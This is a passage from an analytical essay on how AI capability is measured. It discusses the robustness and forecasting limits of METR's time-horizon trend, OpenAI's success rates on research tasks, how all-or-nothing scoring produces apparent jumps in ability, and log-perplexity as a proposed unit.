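Trying again helps if each run succeeds or fails independently, but not if a system tends to fail the same tasks every time. Nguyen and Fithian's figures fit the second case better. If runs were independent, all of a system's attempts at a task should have had the same outcome about 60% of the time, but they did so 83% of the time.

### A sturdy rate with shaky levels

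METR's human times are estimates, and ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how errors in them would affect the trend. The original analysis treats each human time as exact and ignores people who tried and failed. Counting the failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

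The rate is so much steadier because an error that multiplies all the times by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If the true times were all 2.3 times METR's, horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours would become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and each would still be twice the one before.

An error that grows with the length of the task changes the measured growth rate. ErnestScribbler suggests one that the public data could not test: METR may have given the harder tasks to better engineers. An ordinary engineer's time would then increase faster than METR's figures. If it increased 2.3-fold whenever METR's figure doubled, a doubling time of 4 months on METR's scale would be about 3.3 months in ordinary engineers' time. The growth would still be exponential, because the factor is the same at every doubling. An irregular error, like the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, would make the growth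 depart from an exponential.

METR has revised its numbers several times with similar results. Its January 2026 update enlarged the suite and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, most of which stayed within the earlier margins of error. In March 2026, METR reported fixing a modelling mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models more than those of early ones. The correction lowered recent figures by up to 20%, equivalent to between five and six weeks of progress at the four-month doubling rate.

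A trend can be robust over past data without giving a reliable forecast. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss fitted four reasonable statistical models to METR's data. They fit equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly. Extending the line on METR's chart therefore means choosing one of several continuations that are consistent with the data.

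### From the benchmark to the office

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, many readers take the chart to mean that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But METR itself wrote in its 2025 post that models could not yet reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work, and that it was unclear how the rapid growth related to real-world effects.

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR rated them on 16 kinds of messiness, and that the average task scored 3.2 out of 16 and none scored above 8. Each task has a clear scope, is marked automatically and needs little outside context, whereas an engineer at a company may spend the first hour of a job finding out what the customer meant.

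OpenAI has since measured its agents on tasks from its own researchers' work, also grouped by how long a person would need. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

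Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that horizons on real work are far shorter than forecasts from METR's chart imply. Naam adds that OpenAI's horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than those forecasts predicted. The claim about the length of horizons is convincing, since agents in October still failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks.

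The apparent growth rate depends on the success threshold. Fitting METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's two pairs of figures gives a rough 50% horizon of 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. That is a doubling about every five months, not much slower than on METR's chart. The same curves give an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. All of these horizons are below or near the lower edge of the range OpenAI reported, so they illustrate the problem but should not be used as estimates.

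The two rates differ because success improved most on the longer tasks, which flattens the curve. METR's note of January 2026 warns that, because its curve has only two adjustable numbers, a system that gets better at very long tasks can receive a lower 80% horizon even if it has got no worse at short ones. Some of the slow growth at 80% may therefore come from the shape of the formula. It could also be real, which would matter to an employer who cannot check every result and so cares more about 80% than about 50%.

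### Sudden jumps

Scoring rules can also make gradual improvement look sudden. Around 2022 researchers reported that some abilities, such as adding long numbers, were absent in small language models and appeared abruptly in large ones. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University found that many of these jumps came from all-or-nothing marking. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, performance on the arithmetic problems improved smoothly as models grew.

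Suppose an answer has five digits, and successive models get each digit right 50%, 70%, 90% and 99% of the time. The chance that the whole answer is right is then 3%, 17%, 59% and 95%. The score for whole answers starts near zero and rises much more steeply than the score for digits.

Partial credit is not automatically more accurate than all-or-nothing marking. A telephone number with one wrong digit reaches the wrong person, so for a switchboard the jump in performance is real. The 2023 finding undermines only the inference that a sudden jump in marks reflects a sudden change inside the model.

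In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies track log-perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts each next piece of text, on average, before any further training. Lower is better. Pachocki reported that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once log-perplexity reached about 0.76, and he expected further transformations between 0.68 and 0.70. Microsoft's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819 on the same text. A drop of about 7% on this scale would therefore separate an ordinary strong model from one that produces groundbreaking mathematics.

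Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts the account but doubts how much of the mathematical leap the lower perplexity caused, since everything was improving at the same time. On OpenAI's chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are nearly level, though almost three years separate them and METR's horizons rose throughout that time. A huge gain follows between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The perplexity and horizon curves measure different things, so no change of unit can reconcile them. Perplexity doesn't capture the training that turns a text predictor into a system that reasons and acts, and most of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from that training. Ord worries that the shape of the perplexity curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely, but OpenAI admits that it used only a small amount of text.

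### What would justify a unit

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall" without a scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, and that no such scale exists for AI capability. The argument holds for capability in general. We can still say that the time horizon on METR's tasks has doubled, because minutes have a fixed meaning, but it doesn't follow that the ability behind the horizon has doubled.

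Other sciences have had to justify their units. Physicists prefer kelvin to Celsius partly because it gives laws a simpler form. For example, the volume of a thin gas at constant pressure is proportional to its temperature in kelvin. Elo ratings have a similar but weaker justification. A player rated 100 points higher than an opponent should score about 64%, whether the players are beginners or grandmasters, and anyone with enough game records can check this. If the prediction failed for the highest-rated players, the rating system would need to change at that end of the scale.

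Nguyen and Fithian apply this standard to AI by testing whether human time predicts which tasks a system will solve, and whether equal steps in human time correspond to equal steps in difficulty across the whole scale. On software tasks, METR's unit does well on the first test but fails the second between 2 and 30 minutes. Log-perplexity does less well on prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky commented on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level, so for now log-perplexity is more useful for ranking base models than for forecasting what they can do.

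The outcomes worth predicting lie outside the benchmark, and different outcomes may need different units. Minutes are the natural choice for an employer who wants to know how much labour a successful run saves, because a two-hour task saves twice as much as a one-hour task. A hospital that wants to know how often a nurse must correct a machine needs the error rate. If each doubling of the horizon let a firm hand over another 5% of its work, the logarithm of the horizon would be the better unit for the firm's planning, and METR's exponential curve would correspond to linear growth in the share of work handed over.
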